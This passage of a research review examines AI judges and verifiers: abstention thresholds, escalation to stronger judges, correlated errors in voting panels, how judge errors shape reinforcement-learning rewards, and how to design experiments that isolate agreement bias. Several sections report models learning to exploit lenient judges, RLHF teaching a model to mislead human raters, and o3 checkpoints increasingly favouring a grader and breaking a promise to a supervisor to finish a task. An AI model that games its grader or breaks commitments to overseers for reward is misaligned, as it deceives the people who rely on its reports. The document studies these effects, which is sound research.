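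A guarantee is hard to obtain with few labels. With Balaji's standard method, a 10% error target at 90% confidence requires at least 51 accepted cases with no errors. If 5% of the accepted cases are errors, about 195 accepted cases are needed. The method abstains altogether when it cannot find a safe threshold. In one simulated setting, it found a threshold in only 0.4% of attempts, and 69% of those thresholds missed the target. The guarantee still held because every abstention counts as a success. The misses were typically small, with error rates 4% to 12% above the target in relative terms.

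The more serious danger is applying a threshold to harder questions than those it was set on. Balaji applied thresholds from one set of problems to others. The error rate exceeded the target in 40 of the 45 cases where the new problems were harder, and in none of the 27 where they were easier.

### Passing doubtful cases to a stronger judge

Instead of abstaining, a judge can pass the case to a better judge. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) paired JEV, a cheap commercial model that returns only a probability for each possible verdict, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. JEV compared two responses in both orders. If the average probability for its preferred response reached a threshold, its choice stood. Otherwise, GPT-6 Astra judged the pair without seeing JEV's choice.

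For the first two rows of the table, the researchers set the threshold at 0.9 using 96 labeled pairs. For the last row, they used 100 labeled pairs from each of two new sets of tasks and set thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99.

| Test | JEV alone | GPT-6 alone | Combined | JEV decides | Cost relative to GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340 pairs) | 92.8% | 92.4% | 93.7% | 75% | 27% |
| JudgeBench (270 pairs) | 81.3% | 93.0% | 92.2% | 35% | 67% |
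| New tasks (570 pairs) | 76.1% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 26% | 76% |

The method does not guarantee an error rate. Its thresholds are meant to keep the combined accuracy within two points of GPT-6's, so it can save money but depends on GPT-6 being a good judge. It helps little when the proposer is stronger than every available judge.

Tests that ask a judge to choose between two responses do not separate false acceptances from false rejections. Li and colleagues also tested JEV on 3,000 single answers with supporting evidence, where it rejected about as many wrong answers as GPT-6 (80.1% versus 79.6%) but accepted fewer correct ones (94.4% versus 97.1%). On questions like these, escalation would mainly reduce false rejections.

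The method also needs a first judge that is less confident when it is wrong. On 200 general responses with no reference or evidence, JEV was right 53.5% of the time, but its confidence averaged 0.91 and was unrelated to whether it was right. GPT-5.4 did little better, with 56% accuracy and an average confidence of 0.96. No confidence threshold would have helped JEV on these responses, and of all the tests, this one is the closest to judging answers that the judge cannot verify.

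Nor can escalation repair an error that both judges make. GPT-6 also got 15 of JEV's 75 errors on JudgeBench wrong.

### Why extra votes add little

A panel combines several verdicts on the same answer into one, usually by majority vote. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78.4% of the time. If they always err on the same answers, the majority is still right only 70% of the time.

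Real panels fall between these extremes. The correlation ρ between two judges' errors is 0 when one judge's mistakes say nothing about the other's, and 1 when both always fail together. For n judges with the same average correlation, the panel carries roughly as much information as this number of independent judges:

n<sub>eff</sub> = n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

To predict the accuracy of a vote, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, assume that each question has its own probability q that a judge gets it right. If judges are right with probability p on average, q follows a beta distribution with parameters ps and (1 − p)s, where s = 1/ρ − 1. A high ρ pushes q toward 0 or 1, so on most questions nearly all the judges are right or nearly all are wrong. For judges that are right 70% of the time, the formulas give:

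| Error correlation | Majority of three | Majority of five | Independent judges that five are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.4% | 83.7% | 5 |
| 0.2 | 74.5% | 76.5% | 2.8 |
| 0.7 | 70.4% | 70.6% | 1.3 |
| 0.95 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 1.04 |

Yang and colleagues measured these correlations in July 2026 by asking the same model several times which of two answers was better. The correlations were between 0.944 and 0.972 for Qwen3 models and between 0.664 and 0.706 for MiniMax models, so the bottom two rows are close to the measured cases. Accuracy predictions were typically off by 7.8 points when they assumed independence and by 0.8 points when they used the formula with correlation. Some of this good fit is expected because the researchers estimated the correlation from the same votes.

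Five votes by the smallest Qwen3 model raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. That model is a poor example of voting because it is right less than half the time, and a majority of independent judges that weak would do worse than one of them. In a better example from Nie and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b judged proofs repeatedly, and its true negative rate (TNR) at a fixed rate of false rejections rose with the first extra votes and then leveled off.

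Using different models as judges helps, but the benefit is limited because they tend to make the same errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of items. On two similar datasets the best member beat the panel, although a developer without labels would not know which member to pick. The answer key was the majority opinion of 100 people, so some of the shared errors may actually be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

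More accurate judges can share more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an error correlation of 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, whose accuracies were between 91% and 93%. Together the three were worth 1.4 independent judges. The average correlation between frontier models and small open-weight models was only 0.07. A mixed panel of 11 was worth 3.8 independent judges, but the weaker models also added errors, and the panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models alone.

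Majority voting can increase false acceptances. Suppose three independent judges each accept 96% of correct answers and reject 25% of wrong ones, like the lenient judge in the earlier examples. By majority vote, they accept 99.5% of correct answers but reject only 15.6% of wrong ones, because each judge usually misses the error. If one rejection is enough to reject an answer, the panel rejects 57.8% of wrong answers and still accepts 88.5% of correct ones. The minority veto used by Jain and colleagues works on the same principle, but its benefit shrinks as judges share more errors. If all three judges always give the same verdict, the panel accepts and rejects answers at the same rates as a single judge under either rule.

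## What a model learns when such a judge sets its reward

A judge that only grades finished answers leaves the proposer as it was. When its verdicts become a training reward, its errors also shape the model that writes the next answers. Researchers call the model in training the policy. In a common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), training on verdicts repeats four steps:

1. The policy writes several answers to one question, often eight.
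2. The judge gives each answer a reward, 1 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect".
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. The result is the answer's advantage. Most versions also divide it by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.
4. The program adjusts the policy so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

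These steps don't use the ground truth. If the judge accepts all eight answers, or rejects all eight, every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing from that question.

### How judge errors shrink the signal

Suppose a share a of the policy's answers to a question are correct, and the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct. A correct answer then earns TPR on average, and a wrong one earns 1 − TNR. The group's average reward is a × TPR + (1 − a)(1 − TNR). Subtracting it gives the expected advantages:

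correct answer: (1 − a)(TPR + TNR − 1) = (1 − a) × J

wrong answer: −a × (TPR + TNR − 1) = −a × J

With a perfect judge, these would be 1 − a and −a, so errors of this kind multiply the learning signal by Youden's J. Extra leniency that applies equally to right and wrong answers does not change J.

The table applies this to the TNRs that Zhou and colleagues measured for one judge, 0.68 with a weak proposer and 0.17 with a strong one. It assumes a TPR of 0.96 and a policy that is right half the time.

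| | Perfect judge | TNR 0.68 | TNR 0.17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward for a correct answer | 1 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Average reward for a wrong answer | 0 | 0.32 | 0.83 |
| J | 1 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Groups of eight with identical verdicts | 0.8% | 2.8% | 41% |
| Training steps needed, as a multiple | 1 | 1.6 | 7.7 |

The last row uses a rule of thumb from *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) that the number of steps needed grows as 1/J. Dividing by the standard deviation recovers part of the lost signal, because the most lenient judge's verdicts vary less. In large groups, the signal in the last column is then about three times weaker than in the middle one, instead of five. But the division also magnifies the effect of chance errors.

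A low J also compresses the reward, as it does reported scores. With a TNR of 0.17, a policy that went from getting every answer wrong to getting every answer right would raise its average reward by only 0.13.

J may also fall during training. If a policy's mistakes become harder to spot as it improves, the judge's performance moves from the middle column toward the last one. Gupta and Joshi cite evidence that some trained verifiers lose accuracy this way. The two TNRs above, however, come from fixed sets of answers, not from a training run.

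### Slower learning or a different outcome

Rad and colleagues derived how the share of wrong answers, p, changes during training when the judge's errors are random. In the simplest case:

rate of change of p = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, however small, p falls toward 0. If J is 0, the policy drifts without improving. If J is negative, the policy comes to give mostly wrong answers. Random errors that leave J positive would therefore change how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up.

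To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and randomly flipped some of the pass-or-fail results. The table shows the share of 594 other problems that the model solved on its first try after 1,410 training steps, averaged over five runs. The untrained model solved 12.8%.

| J | Correct programs rejected | Wrong programs accepted | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
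| 0.7 | 10% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.2% |

As predicted, the sign of J determined whether the policy improved or got worse. The experiment does not show that the noisy runs would have caught up with the clean one, because training stopped while they were still behind. The formula also fits the last row poorly, since a J of −0.1 should do damage slowly and this policy lost almost everything. Rad and colleagues suspect that failing policies wrote longer answers, which the training software cut off and scored as 0, lowering J further.

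### Whether false acceptances cost more

Two of these runs have the same J of 0.3. The policy solved 16.0% of problems in the run where all the errors were false rejections and 14.6% in the run where all were false acceptances. This 1.4-point difference is the main direct evidence that false acceptances do more harm than false rejections at equal J, and it comes from one small model on one kind of task.

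Rad and colleagues connect the result to their formula for the end of training, but the formula implies the opposite. In it, the share of wrong answers eventually shrinks as 1/t², where t is training time, if there are no false rejections, but only as 1/t if there are some.

Their formula for the speed of learning fits better. If every question were as hard as the average one, 12.8% of answers would be correct at the start. The standard deviation σ would be 0.19 with only false rejections and 0.44 with only false acceptances, so the policy trained with false rejections should learn about 2.3 times as fast. With only eight answers per group, the difference shrinks to about 25%, because most of that policy's groups contain no accepted answer to learn from.

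Under the same formula, false acceptances become less harmful than false rejections once the policy is right more than half the time. This would apply to a strong model on questions it usually gets right. Rad and colleagues' experiment cannot test this, since none of their policies solved more than about a fifth of the problems.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) say that their results in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* do not establish a general preference either, although Gupta and Joshi cite them for the advice to put precision first. Plesner and colleagues' experiment applied each kind of error to a whole group of answers at once, so swapping the two error rates leaves the learning signal unchanged, apart from penalties for bad formatting.

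### How much noise training tolerates

Plesner and colleagues show that a policy can learn well even when many of its rewards are reversed. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 basic Python problems and, with a set probability, reversed the test results for the whole group of answers to a problem. With correct results, the policy scored 0.890 on other problems. Its score stayed within one point of that when they reversed up to 20% of groups (J = 0.6), fell by about two points at 30% (J = 0.4), and dropped substantially at 40%. There were only 90 validation problems, and the 95% interval at 20% allows for a loss of up to 2.9 points.

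Gupta and Joshi report that Lv and colleagues went further and flipped the rewards for 40% of questions (J = 0.2). Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without flips. However, Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when rewards were flipped for 30% of questions (J = 0.4), although the theory predicts only slower learning at that level.

Reversing a whole group is a mild error because the comparisons between its answers are either all kept or all reversed. As long as fewer than half the groups are reversed, the correct comparisons outweigh the reversed ones over time. When Plesner and colleagues instead reversed the results of 10% of individual answers, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 when they reversed 10% of whole groups.

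They also replaced the tests with AI judges, which predicted whether each program would pass. The policy's best score was 0.900 with the real tests, 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct results, but a larger share of what the small judge accepted was wrong. The small judge was also the only one smaller than the policy. With it, the policy's score peaked early and then fell to 0.652, while the rewards from the judge kept rising. The final score was still well above the untrained policy's 0.487. Each judge had only one run, and the two judges differ in more than their error rates.

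Gupta and Joshi give another reason for caution: 44 of the 46 training studies they reviewed used a Qwen model. They describe an experiment by Shao and colleagues in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a mathematics test by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. One possible explanation is that the Qwen model's earlier training data included many of the test problems. If so, when a Qwen policy improves despite noisy rewards, some of the improvement may come from its earlier training.

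### Errors a policy can learn to trigger

After reviewing 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of a judge's errors matters more than their rate. Errors are random if, among correct answers and among wrong ones, they occur regardless of what the answer contains. They are systematic if they depend on some feature of the question or answer. A policy can learn to produce a feature that triggers systematic errors, but it cannot learn to cause random ones.

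Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and systematic checker errors in arithmetic, where they controlled every error. Moderate random errors and systematic false rejections mostly delayed learning. Even a checker that rejected every correct answer written in English only caused a delay, because one policy learned to answer in Chinese. Systematic false acceptances did more harm. Some policies stopped improving early, and others fell to almost no correct answers.

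The judge's error rate at the start of training did not predict which would happen. For example, a checker that accepted near misses on both sides of the right number made learning stall. Accepting them on only one side produced fewer errors at the start but worse results, probably because it taught the policy to aim too high or too low. J has the same weakness when used as a forecast, because it measures the judge's errors on the policy's current answers, which will change later.

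With a perfect checker on every tenth step, training that would have stalled was only delayed, but preventing a collapse took a perfect checker on every second step. In most cases the policy kept producing the feature that earned false acceptances and combined it with correct work.

Models trained on AI judges' verdicts have also learned to exploit the judges, earning high rewards while their answers got worse. Wen and colleagues found a similar problem with human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), where training a model on human approval led people to approve more of its wrong answers.

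### A lenient judge teaches guessing

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what a policy learns from its judge. In 814 training runs, Yue and Vance taught Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer factual questions from memory or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned a reward of 1, a rejected one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5. In each run, they trained the policy on 750 questions and tested it on about 750 others.

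The rewards came from an answer key, five judges that graded without a reference answer and were about the same size as the policies, or better-informed judges such as Claude Sonnet 5.5. The five smaller judges gave a probability that an answer was correct, so the researchers could make them stricter by raising the acceptance threshold.

At the usual threshold of 0.5, the judge Qwen3.5-9B accepted 87% of Llama's correct answers and 49% of its wrong ones on one set of questions. This makes guessing worthwhile. If Llama has a chance x of being right, its average reward for answering is 0.87x + 0.49(1 − x). That is more than the reward of 0.5 for "I don't know" once x exceeds about 3%, whereas with an answer key x would have to exceed 50%.

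Llama learned to answer almost every question. It gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 after training with the answer key.

Policies mostly did not carry over the wrong answers their judges had accepted to new questions. On the training questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the policy it had trained 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was 3 points. The main harm from a lenient judge was therefore that the policy did not learn when to abstain.

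### A strict judge removes a category

To encourage abstention, Yue and Vance raised the judge's threshold until it accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers. When Qwen3.5-9B judged Llama, it had to assign an answer a probability above 0.98 of being correct to accept it. At this threshold, the judge accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 56% of correct ones. For instance, it rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic, despite assigning it a probability of 0.96.

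Llama learned to stop answering questions about the capitals of former states. Before training, it correctly named 187 of 270 such capitals on a separate test. Afterwards it replied "I don't know" to 98% of the questions it had answered correctly, including those about the Roman Empire and Yugoslavia, but still answered nearly all the questions about present-day states. When the researchers prevented it from replying "I don't know", it gave the right capital in 94% of the cases it had refused, so training had not erased the answers.

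Only 17 of the 750 training questions were about the capital of a former state. Llama had answered 12 of them correctly, and the judge had rejected 11 of those answers. To test whether these verdicts were the cause, Yue and Vance copied a judge's rejections into a fixed list and changed only the 12 verdicts by hand.

| Rejections copied from | Correct former-state answers rejected | Known former-state capitals that Llama refused |
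|---|---|---|
| Moderately strict judge | 0 of 12 | 5% |
| Moderately strict judge | 12 of 12 | 90% |
| Strict judge | 0 of 12 | 31% |
| Strict judge | 4 of 12 | 85% |
| Strict judge | 12 of 12 | 97% |

The moderately strict judge accepted as many answers as the answer key did. In those two rows, Llama abstained on 6% to 8% of new questions overall, so a developer tracking the abstention rate would not have noticed the loss.

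The reward rule explains much of this. At the strict threshold, the judges accepted 13% to 45% of correct answers about former states and 54% to 92% of those about present-day ones. Since "I don't know" always earned 0.5, refusing earned more on average in the first category and answering earned more in the second. The policy's behavior therefore differed almost completely between the two categories, even though the judges' acceptance rates differed only in degree. The row with four rejections also fits, because accepting the other eight correct answers means accepting about 8 of the 17 in the category, just under half. But the reward rule can't explain everything, since Llama refused 31% of the capitals even when the strict list accepted all 12 answers.

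A moderate threshold did not reliably keep Llama from refusing questions it could answer. With two of the four judges, it gave about a third as many wrong answers as under the default threshold and earned almost the same true reward, but it refused 42% and 38% of the questions it could answer about capitals of former states. With the other two judges, it refused 3% and 7%.

### Five judges, or none

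A majority vote of five judges did not help when Yue and Vance made it equally strict. It rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 training answers, and the two policies then refused to name 85% and 95% of the capitals they had known. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of three others usually rejected it too.

This result is for strict panels, and a looser one might do better. The panel distinguished right answers from wrong ones more accurately than its members did. If its threshold had been loosened until it accepted as many wrong answers as a single judge at a medium threshold, it would have rejected two of the 12 answers for one policy and four for the other, while single judges rejected four to eight. Yue and Vance did not train a policy with the looser panel.

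Training worked better with no judge at all. The untrained model first answered each question 32 times. If at least 20 answers agreed, that answer became the key, and otherwise only "I don't know" earned a reward. Policies trained this way scored on average 0.2 points below those trained with the real answer key, on a scale of 0 to 100. Qwen policies refused to name 9% of the former-state capitals they had known, and Llama policies refused 11%.

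The method works because the policy only has to learn when its own answers are reliable. It cannot correct a mistake the model makes consistently, since 20 identical wrong answers are treated as the correct answer. Qwen was overconfident on one set of trivia questions, where its answers were right only half the time even when 29 of 32 samples agreed. The method scored 3.4 points lower on that set than training with the answer key until the researchers raised the cutoff. A developer would need some labeled questions to find the right cutoff.

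Better-informed graders still did better than the model's own vote, by 2.0 points with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as judge and by 3.1 points with a judge that had the reference answer. But little of what these graders knew about individual answers carried over to new questions. Their knowledge corrected about one more answer in a hundred than the model's own vote did.

### Siding with the grader

In the experiments so far, a policy adapts to whatever its judge rewards. A policy might also learn, more generally, to work out what its grader will reward and do that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in four versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.

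They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. For one copy, the documents described an automated grader that rewards one coding style and users or company leaders who prefer another. For the other copy, the two styles were swapped. The style each copy writes in should indicate whether it follows the grader or the users or leaders.

Later versions sided more with the grader on average across 14 coding tests. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two. Behavior changed much less over the run when the conflict was between users and leaders, so later versions had not simply become more responsive to any stated preference.

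Another test put honesty in conflict with finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete the task only by using it. The table shows how often two of the o3 versions broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
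| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Højmark and colleagues examined several explanations for the change, including that later versions absorb the documents better, and found none that accounted for it. The graders in their documents had clear preferences and were not weak judges making mistakes. If the result carries over to weak judges, a policy that has learned that its judge tends to accept plausible wrong answers may give them, even when it could have given the right one.

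### When a strong model can outgrow a weak judge

The best-known argument for optimism is weak-to-strong generalization. In 2023, OpenAI researchers led by Collin Burns fine-tuned strong models on labels from weaker ones, and the strong models typically became more accurate than the models that labeled their data. A strong model may already have a good idea of the right answer, so the labels only need to draw it out. However, the strong models in this work learned to imitate labels rather than to search for answers that a judge would accept.

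To test which errors a policy can outgrow, Yue and Vance recently compared each error's effect on new questions with its effect on the training questions. On their scale, 0 means the error does not spread to new questions, and 1 means it spreads fully.

| Judge's error | Share of the effect that reaches new questions |
|---|---|
| Rejecting a random half of the questions of each type | 0.04 |
| Accepting wrong answers that other judges reject | 0.09 |
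| A real judge's rejections, copied | 0.26 |
| Accepting wrong answers that are long | 0.67 |
| Rejecting mainly certain types of question | 0.77 to 0.87 |

The policies learned errors that followed a visible pattern and eventually overcame the others. This helps explain why some studies found training robust to wrong rewards while others found it fragile. Lv and colleagues flipped rewards at random, and their Qwen policy's performance fell only slightly. Zhu and Kang, whose results Gupta and Joshi report, used wrong answer keys drawn from the model's own mistakes. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong keys grew, by up to 9.8 points. A judge that makes the same mistakes as the policy is closer to Zhu and Kang's setup than to random flipping.

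A positive J across all questions is therefore not enough, because a judge can have one and still reject most correct answers of one kind, as the strict judges did with former states.

How much false rejections harm training also depends on whether the policy can decline to answer. Rad and colleagues' policies had to write a program every time, so rejecting a correct program only meant they learned less. In Yue and Vance's experiments, the policies could safely say "I don't know", so false rejections taught them to stop answering. Even an answer key can have this effect. On one set of questions, the key accepted only a narrow range of wordings and rejected 37% to 39% of correct answers. Four of six Qwen policies trained with it ended up saying "I don't know" to every question.

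More training can make up for random errors only if nothing limits how far the policy moves from the untrained model. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far, as Yue and Vance did. In Rad and colleagues' analysis, the policy then settles where the penalty balances the reward, and a lower J leaves it closer to where it started, however long training continues.

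## Designing an experiment that isolates the bias

A judge that accepts half of a strong model's wrong answers may be deferring to the model. It may also be unable to find the mistakes, expect most answers to be right, be persuaded by a fluent argument, or trust the answer because of the model's name. Sometimes the judge is right and the answer key is wrong. Earlier studies each rule out some of these explanations, and an experimenter can combine their methods to test all of them.

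The design below uses 400 programming problems, three proposers of different strengths and four judges weaker than the strongest proposer. Only two of the judges come from that proposer's model family. Each proposer supplies one correct and one wrong program for every problem. A judge sees one program at a time and gives a verdict and a probability that the program is correct.

Each program appears in six versions. The proposer's argument is either included or left out, and the program has either no source label, the label "a small model" or the label "a leading model". With 2,400 programs and four judges, that makes 57,600 assessments. AI judges start every assessment in a fresh conversation, but a human judge should see only one version of each program, because people would remember the earlier ones. Each judge also tries to solve every problem 16 times without seeing any proposer's program.

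### Telling bias from lack of skill

The experimenter tells the judge, truthfully, that half the programs under every label are correct. If the judge uses its evidence properly, the probabilities of correctness it gives should then average 50%, however little it can check. A judge that can check nothing should answer 50% every time. Any excess over 50% in the average measures agreement bias, and the difference between the average probabilities for correct and wrong programs measures skill. The table shows hypothetical results.

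| | Average probability, correct programs | Average probability, wrong programs | Excess over 50% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge that cannot check and knows it | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Judge that agrees with everything | 95% | 95% | 45 | 0 |
| Typical judge, program alone | 70% | 40% | 5 | 30 |
| Same judge, with argument | 85% | 65% | 25 | 20 |
| Same judge, with argument and "leading model" label | 88% | 72% | 30 | 16 |

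The share of programs a judge accepts is a worse measure of bias than the average probability of correctness it assigns. Suppose half the programs are correct, and the judge finds a fatal flaw in half the wrong ones and in none of the correct ones. Each program in which it finds no flaw has a 67% chance of being correct, so it should accept all of these. An unbiased judge would therefore accept 75% of the programs, though its probabilities would still average 50%.

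The method fails if the judge ignores the stated 50%, so the experimenter should sometimes ask the judge for a probability before showing it the program. In half the trials, the experimenter should ask how likely the program is to be wrong, in case the judge favors high numbers.

### What each comparison rules out

With an even split of correct and incorrect programs, the base rate can't explain the judge's agreement, because each program is as likely to be wrong as right and accepting every program no longer scores well.

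Pairing a right and a wrong answer to each problem keeps problem difficulty the same for both groups. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) used 114 such pairs of circuit designs written in Verilog, a hardware language. Twelve AI judges rejected correct designs 325 times and accepted buggy ones 59 times, the opposite of agreement bias. But most of the buggy designs came from Qwen2.5-Coder models, while the correct ones were the benchmarks' reference solutions. The two groups may therefore differ in style, and stronger proposers might have made less obvious mistakes. Taking both designs from the same proposer avoids the difference in style.

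The judge's solve rate on each problem shows whether low skill explains its errors. If the excess agreement appears only on problems the judge never solves, the judge agrees when it cannot check. If it also appears on problems the judge always solves, the judge is failing to make checks it could probably make. The division is rough because a judge can sometimes check a program it could not have written.

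*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* shows that a judge's low skill can easily be mistaken for bias. The researchers took cases where a judge's own answer was wrong or worse than a rival's, and measured how likely the judge was to vote for it anyway. They then replaced the judge's answer with a third model's wrong or inferior answer to the same question, and measured how likely the judge was to vote for that one. The judges' uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of what earlier methods had measured as self-preference.

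Comparing the judge's verdicts on the same program with and without its argument measures persuasion. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026), GPT-4o-mini abandoned a correct answer in 18 of 64 cases after reading another model's wrong analysis, and in 1 of 64 without it. Attributing the analysis to "a teammate" hardly changed the result (17 of 64), so nearly all of the effect came from the content.

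Source labels can still affect whether a model changes its answer. In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, Tang and Lin (2026) gave models the same two-sentence argument against their initial answer, attributed either to another assistant or to one specialized in the subject. The specialist label made three models change their answers 4.4 to 5.6 percentage points more often. For four newer models, the pooled increase was 2.0 points. This smaller test gives a cleaner estimate of the label's effect than their main experiment, in which the prompts also differed in filler text.

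The labels need to appear on both right and wrong programs. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), authority labels raised a score for endorsing falsehoods from 0.255 to 0.397 when all the other answers shown were wrong, but had little effect when some or all were right. Every proposer's programs also need to appear under both labels, to separate the effect of the label from the quality of the work. Chae and colleagues crossed the displayed source with the actual source in this way.

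Using several proposers and judges helps identify the cause of a judge's error. A judge that overrates every proposer's programs is generally lenient. If all the judges overrate one proposer's wrong programs, those mistakes are probably hard to spot. If only judges from that proposer's model family overrate them, the cause is more likely to be shared mistakes or a familiar style.

### Why the errors should be the proposer's own

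An experimenter could save time by planting errors in correct programs. The correctness labels would be reliable, and the right and wrong versions would differ in only one place. But the judge may miss planted errors at a very different rate than it misses the proposer's own errors.

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, explains why. Each wrong answer has its own chance α of getting past the judge, which may be close to 0 for an obvious slip and close to 1 for a mistake the judge would also make. Planted errors have a different mix of α from the proposer's own errors, so a judge can catch most of them and still miss the ones its proposer tends to make. For judges used in training, Gupta and Joshi likewise recommend measuring errors on the policy's own answers.

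The variation in α across wrong answers matters as well as its average. If every wrong answer had an α of 0.3, only 0.24% would pass five checks in a row. In Han's example, α also averages 0.3 but varies enough that two verdicts on the same answer have a correlation of 0.3, and about 4.9% pass all five.

Judging each wrong answer twice is enough to estimate this correlation. If m<sub>1</sub> is the share accepted on one pass and m<sub>2</sub> the share accepted on both:

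ρ = (m<sub>2</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>²)/[m<sub>1</sub>(1 − m<sub>1</sub>)]

With 30% accepted on one pass and 15.3% on both, ρ is 0.063/0.21, or 0.3. Han tested these methods only on simulated data, so evidence that natural errors are harder to catch has to come from elsewhere.

On 42 circuit designs that had both kinds of bug, Mahmud's judges missed the natural bug in 28 of 504 verdicts and the planted bug in nine of 504. Ten of the 12 judges missed more natural bugs than planted ones. The reported p-value for the difference (below 0.001) is probably too small, because the 504 verdicts cover only 42 designs and are not independent. Mahmud suggests that judges miss more natural bugs because these sit in code that a model wrote to look right, whereas a planted bug changes one visible symbol.

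*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) reports a larger difference for database queries. The system withheld 70% to 90% of answers with planted errors of the kinds AI judges check for, but only 43.7% of the wrong answers the model had produced itself. It also withheld about a third to two-fifths of the unaltered comparison answers, all labeled correct, so it may have barely distinguished the model's own errors from correct answers.

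A few planted errors are still useful for confirming that a judge can find any mistakes at all, but they should not replace natural errors in the main comparison. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), a test with 100 planted errors, says it is unknown how well its results carry over to errors that occur naturally in papers.

Requiring a correct and a wrong program from the same proposer excludes problems the proposer always fails, which may include those that expose its most serious misconceptions. The experimenter can test these problems separately, using correct programs from another source, but the correct and wrong programs will then differ in style.

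### What an even split gains and loses

An even split of correct and wrong programs gives a more precise TNR. If 90% of 800 programs were correct, the TNR would be calculated from 80 wrong ones, and an estimate of 0.50 would have a margin of error of 11 percentage points. An even split provides 400 wrong programs, which reduces the margin to about five points.

The split also makes the judge's situation less realistic, because in practice a judge may have good reason to trust the proposer. It also changes the share of accepted answers that are correct. For a judge with a TPR of 0.95 and a TNR of 0.50, that share is 66% in the experiment but 94% when the proposer is right 90% of the time.

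A smaller second trial can restore the natural mix of correct and incorrect answers and tell the judge the proposer's true accuracy. If the proposer is correct 90% of the time, the judge's probabilities that its answers are correct should average 90%. This trial would show whether a judge that is unbiased when half the answers are correct gives too much weight to a good record.

### Checking the answer key

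Labeling errors can look like agreement bias. If a share e of the programs labeled incorrect are actually correct, the measured TNR is (1 − e) × TNR + e × (1 − TPR). With a TPR of 0.95, mislabeling 22% of them lowers a TNR of 0.50 to 0.40. The share of all programs that are correct is then 61%, not the 50% the labels imply, so a perfectly calibrated judge would seem to have a bias of 11 points. The risk is greatest with strong proposers because they make fewer real mistakes.

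Mahmud found six faulty pairs among 120. In each, the "buggy" design behaved the same as the correct one but failed its test because of quirks in the simulator. Those six pairs accounted for half of the missed bugs. Removing them lowered the false acceptance rate from about 8% to 4.3%.

Elasky and colleagues found far more problems in BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks from their early debate experiments. AI reviewers read each debate along with the task and its tests, and flagged 646 tasks (57%). One task specified a series covering every day between two dates, inclusive, but its test required one day fewer. Another test required three files with the same name in one folder, which is impossible.

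The researchers changed the specification or tests of 768 tasks and excluded four. They ran every new test on the benchmark's reference solution. This catches tests that reject a good program but misses errors in the reference itself. About a quarter of the reported issues were minor and would not change a verdict, so the 57% is not a rate of wrong labels. The review also had little outside validation, although it flagged nine of ten tasks that users had publicly reported.

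For their main experiments, Elasky and colleagues excluded benchmarks that were saturated or noisily labeled. They also excluded mathematics graded by its final answer, where a correct answer can rest on an unjustified step. In one trial debate, for example, the proposer asserted without justification that a linear sequence gives the maximum. The instructions should therefore define "correct" exactly, and the answer key should use the same definition.

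Auditors should pick cases without seeing the verdicts. If they examine only cases where the judge disagrees with the key, every correction will favor the judge.

### Room for error, prompts and shared questions

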